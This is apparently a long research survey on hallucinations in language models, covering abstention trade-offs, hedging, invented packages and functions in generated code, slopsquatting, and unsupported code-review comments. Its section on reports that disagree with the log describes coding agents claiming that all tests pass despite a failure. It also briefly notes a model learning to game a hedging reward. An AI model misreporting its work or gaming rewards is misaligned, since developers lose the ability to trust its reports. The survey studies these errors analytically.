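Refusal rates differ widely between models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about facts at and beyond the edge of their knowledge. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer rather than refusing 98 to 99 percent of the time. The share was 3 to 4 percent for the nano and mini versions of GPT-5, and averaged 11 percent for Claude models.

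Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors on the same facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes part of this drop to caution, saying that the newer models have probably learned the facts but don't state them. The paper doesn't establish this, and in some comparisons the newer model was also smaller, which could explain its lower score.

Kalai and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini gives a more direct estimate. The model's accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent when the prompt stopped it from abstaining, so abstaining had cut its correct answers by about a quarter. It had also prevented about ten wrong answers for each correct one lost, which most users would consider a good trade.

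The number of correct answers a model must withhold rises steeply as the target for errors gets stricter. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that was wrong on 25 percent of questions and could rank its answers by confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. To get errors down to 5 percent, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. If the 5 percent is a share of all questions, the model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong answers per 100 questions to 36 right and 5 wrong, and about one in eight of its remaining answers would be wrong.

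The simulated model was well calibrated, so calibration doesn't prevent the loss. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. The loss depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss in the simulation was still about 28 percent, and it fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or more.

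Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't separate truth from error well enough to escape this trade-off. Their statement that no method comes close to 0.95 on questions that depend on stored knowledge is too strong, since Obeso and colleagues' best probes reached that level on short trivia questions. But trivia tends to concern well-known facts, and the same probes did worse on long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues' own abstaining system also lost many correct answers, much as one would expect from the simulation.

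Yona and colleagues also argue that most progress has come from storing more facts, not from improving models' ability to distinguish what they know from what they don't. In their plot of 2025 models' results on SimpleQA Verified, most leading models answered nearly everything, the cautious ones declined many questions they could have answered correctly, and none came near the ideal. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was much closer to that ideal on AA-Omniscience, with about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong. The published scores don't show whether this reflects better self-knowledge, because they don't include how many of the 36 questions it declined it would have got right.

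### Getting truer answers out of the same memory

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers), a method from 2023, tries to bring out true statements that a model already stores. It converts the activity of an early layer into probabilities for the next token and compares them with the model's final probabilities. It then favours the tokens whose probability rose most between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers.

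Contrasting layers can help when the right answer gains probability in the later layers and a common phrase would otherwise be chosen. It is less promising against confident errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, confident wrong answers emerged as sharply in the last layers as right ones did, so the contrast would tend to favour them too.

Factuality tuning changes the model's weights. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program ranks them by how many of their claims a reference such as Wikipedia supports, or by how consistently the model repeats those claims when asked again. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked answers. Ranking by consistency needs no outside source, but it rewards a misconception that the model repeats every time.

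Training that ranks a model's answers can only choose among answers the model produces. If every draft of a biography contains a different wrong birthday, the highest-ranked draft will probably be one that omits the birthday or makes fewer claims. The model then learns to say less about what it doesn't know. A lower error rate after such training should therefore be reported with the number of correct claims that remain.

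Factual preferences are now one part of a broader reward. In Beam's training for open-ended conversation, a judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer on nine attributes, including correctness, clarity and focus. Reflection AI used only reference answers that had been checked claim by claim and found accurate and up to date, and dropped the 2.6 percent of prompts for which no candidate passed. It also subtracted a penalty for length to offset the judge's preference for long answers. The penalty should also help with accuracy, since a longer answer has more room for false claims.

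Developers can also avoid worsening the problem during fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model loses accuracy as it learns unfamiliar facts from its fine-tuning examples. For tasks that depend on the model's own knowledge, Reflection AI often took the examples from older versions of Beam, which made them less likely to contain unfamiliar facts. It also removed examples in which a model guessed at information that required live data.

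### Saying how sure the model is

Yona and colleagues propose changing the goal so that models don't have to choose between stating an answer flatly and refusing. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer that the model marks as doubtful doesn't count as one. Suppose a model is 60 percent confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Refusing to give any of them loses 60 correct answers, and stating them all flatly adds 40 confident errors. If the model gives the answers and says that it is only fairly sure, the reader gets the 60 correct answers and a reason to check them all.

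Yona and colleagues call the aim "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the confidence in a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence, or how likely it is to give the same answer again. "Faithful" here does not refer to a supplied text. "I am sure" should mean that the model would repeat the answer, and "I think" should mean that it might well give a different one. They consider this easier than eliminating errors because everything the model needs is inside it. Its wording has to reflect how likely it is to repeat the answer, not whether the answer is true.

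The wording would then convey roughly what semantic entropy measures, and it would also miss errors that the model repeats consistently. By this standard, a model that gives the same wrong birthday every time should sound certain. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to be addressed through better training data. By the strict cut-off in *The Alignment Paradox*, confident errors were a small minority of wrong answers, so reporting uncertainty honestly could flag many of the others.

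A hedged error can still do harm, depending on who or what receives it. A doctor who reads "possibly 50 mg, but check" can look up the dose, but a program that extracts the number will use 50. The new definition of hallucination also excludes hedged errors, so a developer could report a lower hallucination rate even if the model makes as many false statements as before. Reports should give both the hallucination rate and the rate of all false statements, hedged or not.

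Yona and colleagues respond to several objections, including that users prefer decisive answers and may mistake hedging for incompetence. They reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without hedging the rest of the answer, and that they are not asking for hedges in creative writing. This addresses users' annoyance with hedging but not the commercial incentive, because a company that trains on user preferences will still reward confident answers if users pick them.

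Another objection is that models do represent truth internally and researchers only need better probes to read it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal for truth covers all obscure facts, because many probes transfer poorly to new kinds of question. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess to misconduct and found that confessing didn't carry over to hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues' results on unfamiliar subjects are better than these doubts suggest. The two approaches are compatible, since a good probe could also signal when the model should hedge.

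They address the concern that work on uncertainty would take effort away from teaching models more facts. They argue that the two are complementary and that companies already have strong incentives to make their models more knowledgeable.

Training a model to express its uncertainty accurately is the harder problem. A fixed set of hedged examples goes out of date as the model learns, and post-training tends to make models overconfident. A model might also learn to hedge whenever it sees a rare name, regardless of how uncertain it is. Beam's five-level reward failed in a similar way, because the model learned which wording was rewarded. A reward based on how well the wording matched the agreement among repeated answers would be harder to exploit than one based on tone, but it would need many samples for each question.

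The proposal extends to search tools, which Yona and colleagues argue models use too often. They argue that a model that could gauge its own uncertainty could search only when its confidence was low. It could also give less weight to a retrieved page that contradicted an answer it was confident in. This would save time on stable facts such as capitals. But a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final would name Argentina as the champions every time. It would therefore not search, and if it did retrieve a page that named Spain, it might discount it. For facts that change, it is safer to always search, however confident the model is.

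## Both errors in generated code

New versions of software libraries often rename or remove functions. A model writing a program takes some of these details from memory and others from the project it is working on, so a single function it writes can contain both a parametric and a context-unfaithful error.

### What counts as context

The context of a coding task starts with the request, which often describes what a function should do and gives its name and parameters. The context may also include documentation and files from the repository, the folder that holds a project's code, tests and settings. Many developers now use coding agents, in which a model searches the repository, edits files and runs commands in a loop. The agent adds the output of each command to the context.

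If an agent doesn't open the repository file that defines a helper function, the file isn't in the model's context, and any name the model writes for the helper is a guess from its weights. A wrong guess is therefore not unfaithful to the context, and the remedy is a better search of the repository.

The claims in code are usually implicit. A function written in reply to a request implies that it does what the user asked for, and a call to another function implies that the other function exists. A checker can compare each claim with the request, the repository or the library.

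### One function with two errors

Suppose an agent has opened a file that contains this helper:

```python
def parse_order_date(text):
    """Read an order date. The day comes first: 03/04/2026 is 3 April."""
    return datetime.strptime(text.strip(), "%d/%m/%Y").date()
```

A developer asks for a function that reads a file with one order date per line, in the project's usual format, and returns the number of days since the latest order. The model writes:

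```python
from datetime import date, datetime

def days_since_last_order(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        days = [datetime.strptime(line.strip(), "%m/%d/%Y").date() for line in f]
    return max(days).days_until(date.today())
```

The last line calls `days_until`, a method that Python's dates do not have. Nothing in the context mentions it, so it probably came from the weights, which makes it a parametric error. (A date library for Kotlin, another programming language, does have a method called `daysUntil`.)

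The line that builds `days` does not use the helper and reads the month first. This contradicts a file in the model's context, so the error is context-unfaithful. Month-first dates are the American convention and common in published code, so the model's parametric memory may have overridden the file.

When the developer runs the function, it stops at `days_until` with an error message. Replacing the last line with `return (date.today() - max(days)).days` fixes that, but the second error remains. On 10 April 2026, an order from 3 April is 7 days old, but the function reads its date as 4 March and returns 37.

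Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 221 have a day above 12 and stop the program, because no month has that number. Another 132 give a wrong date with no warning. The remaining 12, such as 5 May, come out right because the day and month are the same number, so a test that used only 5 May would pass.

### How published taxonomies sort these errors

In *CodeHalu*, Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran code from 17 models and sorted the failures by what happened during execution. Mapping errors misuse data types or structures, for example by looking up a dictionary key that doesn't exist. Naming errors refer to things that don't exist. Resource errors exhaust memory or exceed numerical limits. In logic errors, the code gives wrong results or degenerates into repetition.

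The naming type covers both of the errors this distinction is meant to separate. One subtype covers modules that don't exist, and the other covers undefined variables and missing attributes. The second would include both `days_until`, an invented part of a public library, and a misspelt variable from the project's own code. A resource error is usually neither kind of hallucination, since a program can run out of memory without containing any misstatement.

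In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted errors by what the code conflicts with, which fits the distinction between the two errors better. They took 230 tasks from real Python repositories, collected ten attempts at each from six models, and had programmers compare the generated code with the original.

| Conflict with | Share of hallucinations | Example | Nearest error |
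|---|---|---|---|
| The task's requirements | 43.5% | Ignoring the requested time zone | Context-unfaithful, if the request states the requirement |
| Factual knowledge | 31.9% | Using a parameter that a library function lacks | Parametric |
| The project | 24.6% | Calling a helper by a wrong name | Context-unfaithful only if the model received the relevant file |

The condition in the last row matters a great deal because Zhang and colleagues' basic set-up gave the models only a description and the function's name and parameters. One model called `generate_default_schema()` where the project had `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. The model had apparently never been given the real name, so it generated one from its weights, even though the taxonomy classifies the error under the project's context.

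Some definitions go further and count every failure as a hallucination. *CodeTD* (2026) defines a code hallucination as code that doesn't solve the problem in the prompt, which makes the hallucination rate equal to the failure rate. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, object that hallucinations, unlike other failures, involve confident but unfounded output. This distinction is hard to apply in practice but worth making, because neither a package registry nor a copy of the documentation would prevent an ordinary bug such as a loop that stops one step too early.

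### Invented packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package hallucination occurs when a model names a package that does not exist. This is normally a parametric error, so *PackMonitor* (2026) classifies it as a failure of factuality.

The first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the other half were tasks that a model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

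Only 7 percent of the outputs included an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's January 2024 list. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7 percent were invented. The average rate was 5.2 percent for commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7 percent for open models.

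Models often repeated the names they invented. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back every time for 43 percent of the prompts and never for 39 percent. Semantic entropy and other methods that look for disagreement between answers would miss the names that came back every time. Asking the model directly worked better, as three of the four models tested this way could tell invented names from real ones with more than 75 percent accuracy.

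Few of the invented package names were misspellings. Only 13 percent were within two characters of a real name, and nearly half differed from every real name by six or more. Only 0.17 percent were names of packages that had since disappeared from the registry. Confusion between programming languages explained more, since 8.7 percent of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

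### The same prompts in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and got 199,840 outputs. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that referred to invented packages.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
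| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The best models appear at first to have made no progress, because GPT-4 Turbo already had a rate of 3.6 percent in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model here, performs about as well as the closed ones, so the gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed.

Both readings need some care because the open models in the first study were mostly small, with 1 to 34 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger. Smaller models that people run on their own computers may still invent names at the old rates.

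The two studies also counted differently. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, without asking the models for suggestions. He checked each name twice against the live registries, and did not count a correct import as an error when the module's name differed from its package's name. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that a simple registry lookup also treats modules that come with a programming language as inventions, because no registry lists them. This had inflated some earlier measured rates for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points. Part of the apparent fall since 2024 could therefore come from better counting.

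The error rate also varies with the type of prompt. In the 2026 data, models invented about 2 to 3 percent of mentions when answering Stack Overflow questions and about 5 percent when given tasks written by a model. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found almost no invented imports when they gave six models realistic tasks from a standard coding benchmark. The risk is small for most everyday programming and is concentrated in requests for unusual libraries.

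None of these results cover current agents that can search a registry before answering, but the coding results in HALLUHARD showed that search doesn't eliminate invented interfaces.

### How an invented name becomes a security risk

Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can ask popular models coding questions, note which invented package names keep coming up, and publish malicious code under one of them. A developer or agent that later follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

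Names that several models invent are the most useful to an attacker. In 2024, 81 percent of the invented names each came from only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five of the 2026 models invented, so registering just one of them could reach users of four companies' products. Outsiders can't register all 104, because four are in namespaces that belong to an organisation and the registries block some others.

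People do install packages with hallucinated names. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an experiment in which Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It received 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated mirrors and security scanners also download new packages, so this figure doesn't measure how many developers were misled.

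Few invented package names have been registered so far. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the 2026 models produced them, 25 (roughly 1 percent) had been registered about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware. Others may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also register names, but Churilov did not inspect most of the files.

He had also accidentally published the list of shared names, which created a small natural experiment. Someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 percent of each group, so publication had no visible effect. But with so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a rise to about 10 percent or more.

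More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had already removed.

### Why a registry lookup stops working

Looking up every package name before installing it does not protect against an attacker who registers a name the model invented, because a lookup shows only that the name exists. The lookup catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it, when installation would fail anyway.

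A lookup still has some value because it can keep a false name out of a project's list of required packages. Without it, the name might stay on the list for months until a new installation fetches whatever someone has since uploaded under that name.

Other evidence can help once a package with that name exists. Hillah and colleagues check a package's age, number of releases, author and summary. In 1,734 pieces of code, these checks raised ten flags that a plain lookup missed, all caused by two packages. The system gave each about a 0.3 probability of being a problem, and the researchers did not judge either to be malicious. A score like this is enough to justify reviewing a package but not blocking it.

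In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used a classifier on similar data and report that half of the 179 names it flagged were already in the registry. That share is probably too high, because one name accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on registered packages and is also the correct import name of a well-known library whose package has a different name. The classifier relied mainly on the number of maintainers and on whether the package linked to a code repository, and an attacker can add such a link for free.

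A package's first upload date is harder to fake. If the package appeared after a model's training data ended, the model cannot have learned about it in training. Unless the name came from a search or the user, the match is a coincidence or an attack. This test fails if the attacker registered the name before the training data ended, which becomes more likely with each new model. A company with a lot to lose can allow only reviewed packages. Spracklen and colleagues consider such a curated list better than a plain lookup, but blunt and in constant need of updating.

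### Invented functions and outdated versions

Most interface errors involve a package that exists. In Zhang and colleagues' data, misuse of particular functions made up 20.4 percent of all hallucinations, and misuse of a library as a whole 2.7 percent. One model wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` to represent a year. The function comes with Python but has no parameter called `year`, so looking up whether the package and function exist would not catch the error.

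Giving a model more of the repository changes which of these errors remain. *XREPOTEST* (2026) tests models on writing unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of code, for real repositories in several languages. In Go, adding context cut missing packages from 23.2 to 3.9 percent of interface errors, while invented functions rose from 71.2 to 85.9 percent. *XREPOTEST* concludes that with the added context, the models picked the right packages but made up plausible methods for them.

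Those figures are shares, so they don't show that the models invented more functions than before. Suppose there were originally 100 errors, including 23 missing packages and 71 invented functions. If context removed 20 of the missing packages and changed nothing else, invented functions would make up 89 percent of the remaining 80 errors. The reported share is slightly lower, so the context may have reduced missing packages without affecting the number of invented functions.

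Models sometimes recall functions that no longer exist. Python 3.8 removed `time.clock()`, which programmers had used to measure processor time, but a model that learned from older code may still call it. If the context contains a settings file that specifies Python 3.8 or later, the call is also context-unfaithful.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a model uses a new language feature that the project's older version lacks. Conflicts with the environment, which include this kind, made up only 0.9 percent of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found. In the 2024 package study, the rate of invented packages was about 10 percent higher for topics that had recently become popular.

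### Code that ignores the request or the repository

The largest group in the same data, at 36.7 percent, was code that did something other than what the description asked or did only part of it. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a separate taxonomy, puts conflicts with the requirements at 39.6 percent. In one of its examples, the problem states that `register_value` is a key in a dictionary, but the model uses it as a value. The paper suggests that the model relied on the meaning of the variable's name.

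Zhang and colleagues also count violations of unstated requirements (insecure, slow or badly styled code), which made up 6.9 percent. If a request doesn't mention security, a model that loads a settings file with an unsafe function has written bad code but hasn't contradicted the request.

Another 12.4 percent of the errors involved things other than code, such as data fields, settings and file locations. When asked to download and unpack an archive, one model added a folder called "archive" to the path, so the program looked for a file that wasn't there. A model cannot have learned a private project's paths or helper names from public code, so Gao and colleagues list private codebases as an especially hard case.

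These proportions come from models that are now very old. The best of the six, GPT-3.5-Turbo, solved about 10 percent of the tasks on its first attempt. *CodeTD* reports that logical errors account for about 78 percent of the incorrect code from more recent models. As models have become better at writing code that runs, a larger share of their incorrect code seems to run but do the wrong thing.

### Reports that disagree with the log

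A coding agent can also hallucinate when it reports on its work. Suppose it runs a project's tests, the log ends with "41 passed, 1 failed", and the agent tells the developer that all tests pass. This is a context-unfaithful hallucination, because the log is in the context and contradicts the report. The taxonomies of Tian and of Zhang do not cover this error because they classify only the generated code. The false report can do more harm than the failing test, because a developer who believes it may not check any further.

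Other versions are harder to catch. The agent may have edited the code after running the tests, so the log applies only to the earlier code. It may have run one file of tests and reported on the whole project. Or it may have written the tests itself, with the same misunderstanding as in the code. A test that expects `days_since_last_order` to return 37 would then pass, and the agent's report would be faithful to the log even though the function is wrong.

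The remedy for the first of these is to stop relying on the model's wording. A test program returns a code that indicates success or failure, and the software around the agent can put that result directly into the report. Rerunning all the tests on the final version deals with late edits and partial runs, but not with a mistaken test, which someone has to compare with the request.

### Which check finds which error

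| Error | Check that finds it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | Registry lookup | A false name that someone has registered |
| Invented function or parameter | Type checking, or running the line | Calls whose types the checker can't work out, and lines that no test reaches |
| Function removed in a newer version | The same, with the project's exact versions installed | Functions that still exist but now behave differently |
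| Wrong name for a project helper | Type checking against the whole repository | A real helper used for the wrong purpose |
| Broken requirement | Tests written from the request | Cases that the tests leave out |
| False report about tests | Comparison with the log, or a new run | Tests that are themselves wrong |

Without running the code, a type checker works out what kind of value each expression produces. In the example, it can establish that `max(days)` is a date and that dates have no `days_until`. Running the code also exposes the error, but only if execution reaches that line, so an invented call in code that handles a rare failure can go unnoticed for years.

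Neither check would find the month-first date, because `"%m/%d/%Y"` is a valid format. Only a test with a suitable date would find it, such as one that expects 7 on 10 April for an order dated 3 April. *CodeTD* considers static tools of little help because so many errors are, like this one, logical. Tests may also be missing, incomplete, resource-intensive or unsafe to run. *CodeTD* therefore tries to predict from a model's attention patterns whether its code is correct before anyone runs it.

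### Retrieving packages, documentation and project code

A model that has a library's documentation in its context doesn't have to recall the interface, but the documentation must match the version the project uses. Documentation for the newest release may describe a function that the installed version lacks. If the model calls that function, the code is wrong even though it is faithful to the documentation.

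Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to reduce how often two open models invented packages. Retrieval added five statements about relevant packages to each prompt, drawn from descriptions of the 20,000 most popular ones. In self-checking, the model checked its own suggestions and tried again if it rejected any. Fine-tuning trained the models on their earlier answers with the invented packages removed. The table shows the percentage of packages that were invented.

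| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Retrieval | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Self-checking | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7 | 10.3 |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, because the model accepted most names as valid. Fine-tuning worked best but weakened coding performance the most. It lowered DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 51.4 to 25.3 percent.

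Retrieval helps small models inconsistently. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them in four programming languages, and retrieval reduced invented packages in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. When prompts already contained made-up package names, the rate of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points, reaching 81 to 95 percent in Ruby. A model that repeats a false name from the request follows a false text, as with the memo that calls Sydney the capital. Retrieval and self-checking helped more against such prompts than methods that only change how the model picks its words.

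For project code, Zhang and colleagues cut each repository into overlapping pieces of 20 lines and added to the prompt the ten pieces that shared the most words with the task. ChatGPT's success rate rose from 10.4 to 12.6 percent and CodeLlama's from 2.2 to 5.2 percent. The gains are small, perhaps because a function's description may share few words with the helper code the function needs. An agent can instead search for a name, open the file and follow the references it finds there. Retrieved code can also be out of date, a problem that *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) examines.

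### Allowing only names that exist

A program can also prevent invented names while the model is writing. At each step it works out the set $A$ of tokens that could continue a valid name, and rules out the rest. The new probability of an allowed token $v$ is

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} P(u)} .$$

The valid package names can come from a registry, and the valid method names for an object can come from a type checker. *PackMonitor* applies this general kind of monitoring to package names.

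The result is always a real name, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose that after `max(days).` the model gives `days_until` a probability of 0.90, `toordinal` 0.06 and `isoformat` 0.04. Only the last two are real methods. With `days_until` ruled out, `toordinal` rises to 0.60, and the model probably outputs it. `toordinal` converts a date into a count of days since the year 1, so the function would run without an error and report that the last order was about 739,700 days ago. The original error was safer here because it stopped the program.

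Similarly, if no real package does what the user wants, a decoder that must produce a valid package name will recommend an irrelevant one. The decoder should therefore let the model answer that it knows of no suitable package. A list of valid names taken from a public registry also includes any that attackers have registered.

### Unlearning invented names

Fine-tuning on valid names had damaged the models' coding, so Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried a more targeted form of training. The model writes code and lists the packages it needs, and a program looks up each name in a copy of the PyPI registry. Training then treats three groups of tokens differently:

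$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{valid}} + 1.25\,\mathcal L_{\text{invented}} + \mathcal L_{\text{other}} .$$

The first term makes the names of real packages more likely. The second makes invented names less likely, using the part of direct preference optimisation that deals with rejected answers. The third keeps the remaining text close to what the model wrote before. Without this term, the model became much worse at coding and sometimes never stopped writing. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues on the new version.

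| | Invented packages: before | After | Average coding score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The smaller model kept its coding ability, and the larger one lost about four points. Both results rest on a narrow test. Training started from only 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented packages, and the 40 test prompts were rewordings of those 20. The test therefore shows that the effect survives rewording, but not how often the models would invent packages for tasks they were not trained on.

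Unlearning also depends on the registry. If an attacker has registered an invented name, the lookup labels it valid, and training then makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. At the registration rate found in 2026, this would affect about one invented name in a hundred after six months. Developers can reduce the risk by using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such names.

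## Unsupported comments in automated code review

Many teams now use a language model to review pull requests, which are proposals to merge a code change. The model receives the diff, the record of lines added and removed, and returns comments in plain language, such as "this loop may never end". A compiler rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist, but it can't check a comment like this. Tests don't check it directly either, because they only run the code. To check the comment, someone first has to work out what it means about the program.

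*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a Java example in which a developer replaced a call that fetches a user's record with an asynchronous one, which lets the program keep running while it waits. The model generated a warning that the change looked vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that puts database commands into a program's input, and a recommendation to use prepared statements. But the diff contains no database query and doesn't change how the program uses its database.

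The warning is context-unfaithful because it presents the danger as part of the change, but nothing in the change supports it. The idea of SQL injection probably came from the model's weights. User IDs, queries and prepared statements often appear together in security advice, so a line containing `getUserId()` may be enough to make the standard warning likely. If the code behind the call is safe, the warning is also a parametric hallucination.

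### Forms of review error

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptRM*, list invented defects, references to things that don't exist, and wrong fixes. Other claims may be true, but nobody can check them without opening other files. The table has an example of each. The comments about `dial` and `orderPathKey` are from *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025), and the one about `isPresent()` is from *HalluJudge*. The loop warning is from *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the review tool CodeRabbit.

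| Form | Comment | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invented defect | Pass `tlsClientConfig` to `dial` | The old and new code both do so already |
| Reference to absent code | Change `orderPathKey` to `orderPath` | `orderPathKey` is not in the diff |
| Wrong fix | Call `isPresent()` on the result of `getHeader` | The result is a plain string, which has no such method |
| Claim that needs other files | Loading the next page may loop forever | The server decides whether there is a next page |

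In Java, `isPresent()` is a method of `Optional`, a wrapper for a value that might be missing. The method that contains the `getHeader` call returns an `Optional`, so the model may have suggested the wrong fix because it confused that method's return value with `getHeader`'s.

### When the evidence is in another file

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues define grounding by the diff alone. They split a comment into claims, and for each claim $c_i$ and diff $D$,

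$$G(c_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some part of } D \text{ directly supports } c_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A partly correct claim gets 0, and one ungrounded claim makes the whole comment a hallucination.

By this definition, the loop warning is a hallucination, and so is a correct warning that a file outside the diff still calls a function with its old arguments. Ding and colleagues' label "Out-Dependent" was for sentences like this, which a document supports only with the help of outside knowledge. A true addition to a summary of the office memo was at worst unnecessary, but in code review it may be the most useful comment, since the developer can already see the diff and may have forgotten the other file.

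If the tool opened that file, the file was part of its context, and the comment can be faithful to it without support from the diff. The diff-only definition therefore suits a tool that received nothing else. Even then, a comment that scores 0 is unsupported but may still be true. In the SQL example, the diff doesn't show whether the function that fetches the record builds its query safely.

### How often it happens

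Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to write review comments and had annotators read 264 comments from each. Between 43 and 47 percent contained hallucinations, most often statements that conflicted with the code. The annotators marked another 22 to 43 percent "Unsure" because judging them required facts about the project. Two of the models also often wrote remarks that reviewed nothing, such as "This is a temporary fix." Hallucination rates were lower for commit messages, which only describe a change, at 14 to 22 percent.

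These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the rates are a poor guide to current tools. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues had annotators check 143 comments by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, and 22 percent were hallucinations under the diff-only definition.

Lin and colleagues collected the largest set of field data, 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply from a developer on GitHub. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of them, discussed 7.3 percent with colleagues and rejected 56.3 percent. In 43.3 percent of the rejections, developers said the problem did not exist, so false alarms made up about 24 percent of the comments with replies. Many of the other rejected comments were sound suggestions that the developer didn't want, such as adding error handling to a prototype.

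That 24 percent is not CodeRabbit's false alarm rate, because developers replied to fewer than one in ten of the roughly 333,000 CodeRabbit comments in the projects. GPT-5.1 also classified nearly all of the replies, with substantial but imperfect agreement with human coders. The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years, which suggests that the tool improved, though developers may also have stopped answering comments they thought were bad. These figures don't measure trust directly, since a developer can reject one comment and still rely on the tool, or ignore the tool without replying.

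### Single signals are weak

Liu and colleagues tested 26 automatic measures on their annotated comments, including the model's uncertainty and how strongly each part of the diff influenced the output. The best single measure had an AUROC of 0.57 for review comments, barely above chance. A combination of measures reached 0.69. Its accuracy was 82.7 percent, only slightly better than flagging every comment, because about 82 percent of the comments in that test were hallucinations.

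The comment about `dial` shows why confidence is a poor signal. The developer had added one argument, `false`, to the call, but the model ignored it and recommended passing an argument that was already there. A second model gave the names in the comment high scores because they came from the diff. The added `false` had hardly any influence on the comment. Like other misreadings, this error would also be hard to catch with a detector that measures use of the source.

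### HalluJudge

HalluJudge uses an LLM judge to compare the comment with the diff. The judge gives a score from 0 to 4:

- 0: the diff supports every claim
- 1: it supports most claims, with minor inconsistencies
- 2: it supports some claims and not others
- 3: it gives very little support
- 4: it contradicts the claims or gives them no support

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the judge. In direct assessment, the prompt contains only the definition and the scale. Few-shot assessment adds five worked examples, one for each score. In multi-step reasoning, the judge has to trace each claim to particular lines, look for conflicts and consider whether the diff contains enough information. In "Tree of thoughts", the judge has to argue that the comment is grounded, argue that it isn't, match each claim to lines of the diff, and check whether the comment goes beyond the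 change. It then decides which argument has the best evidence.

The software company Atlassian generated the 143 comments with its own review tool for 97 pull requests in 14 internal projects. The table shows F1 scores.

| Strategy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Direct | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.79 | 0.67 |

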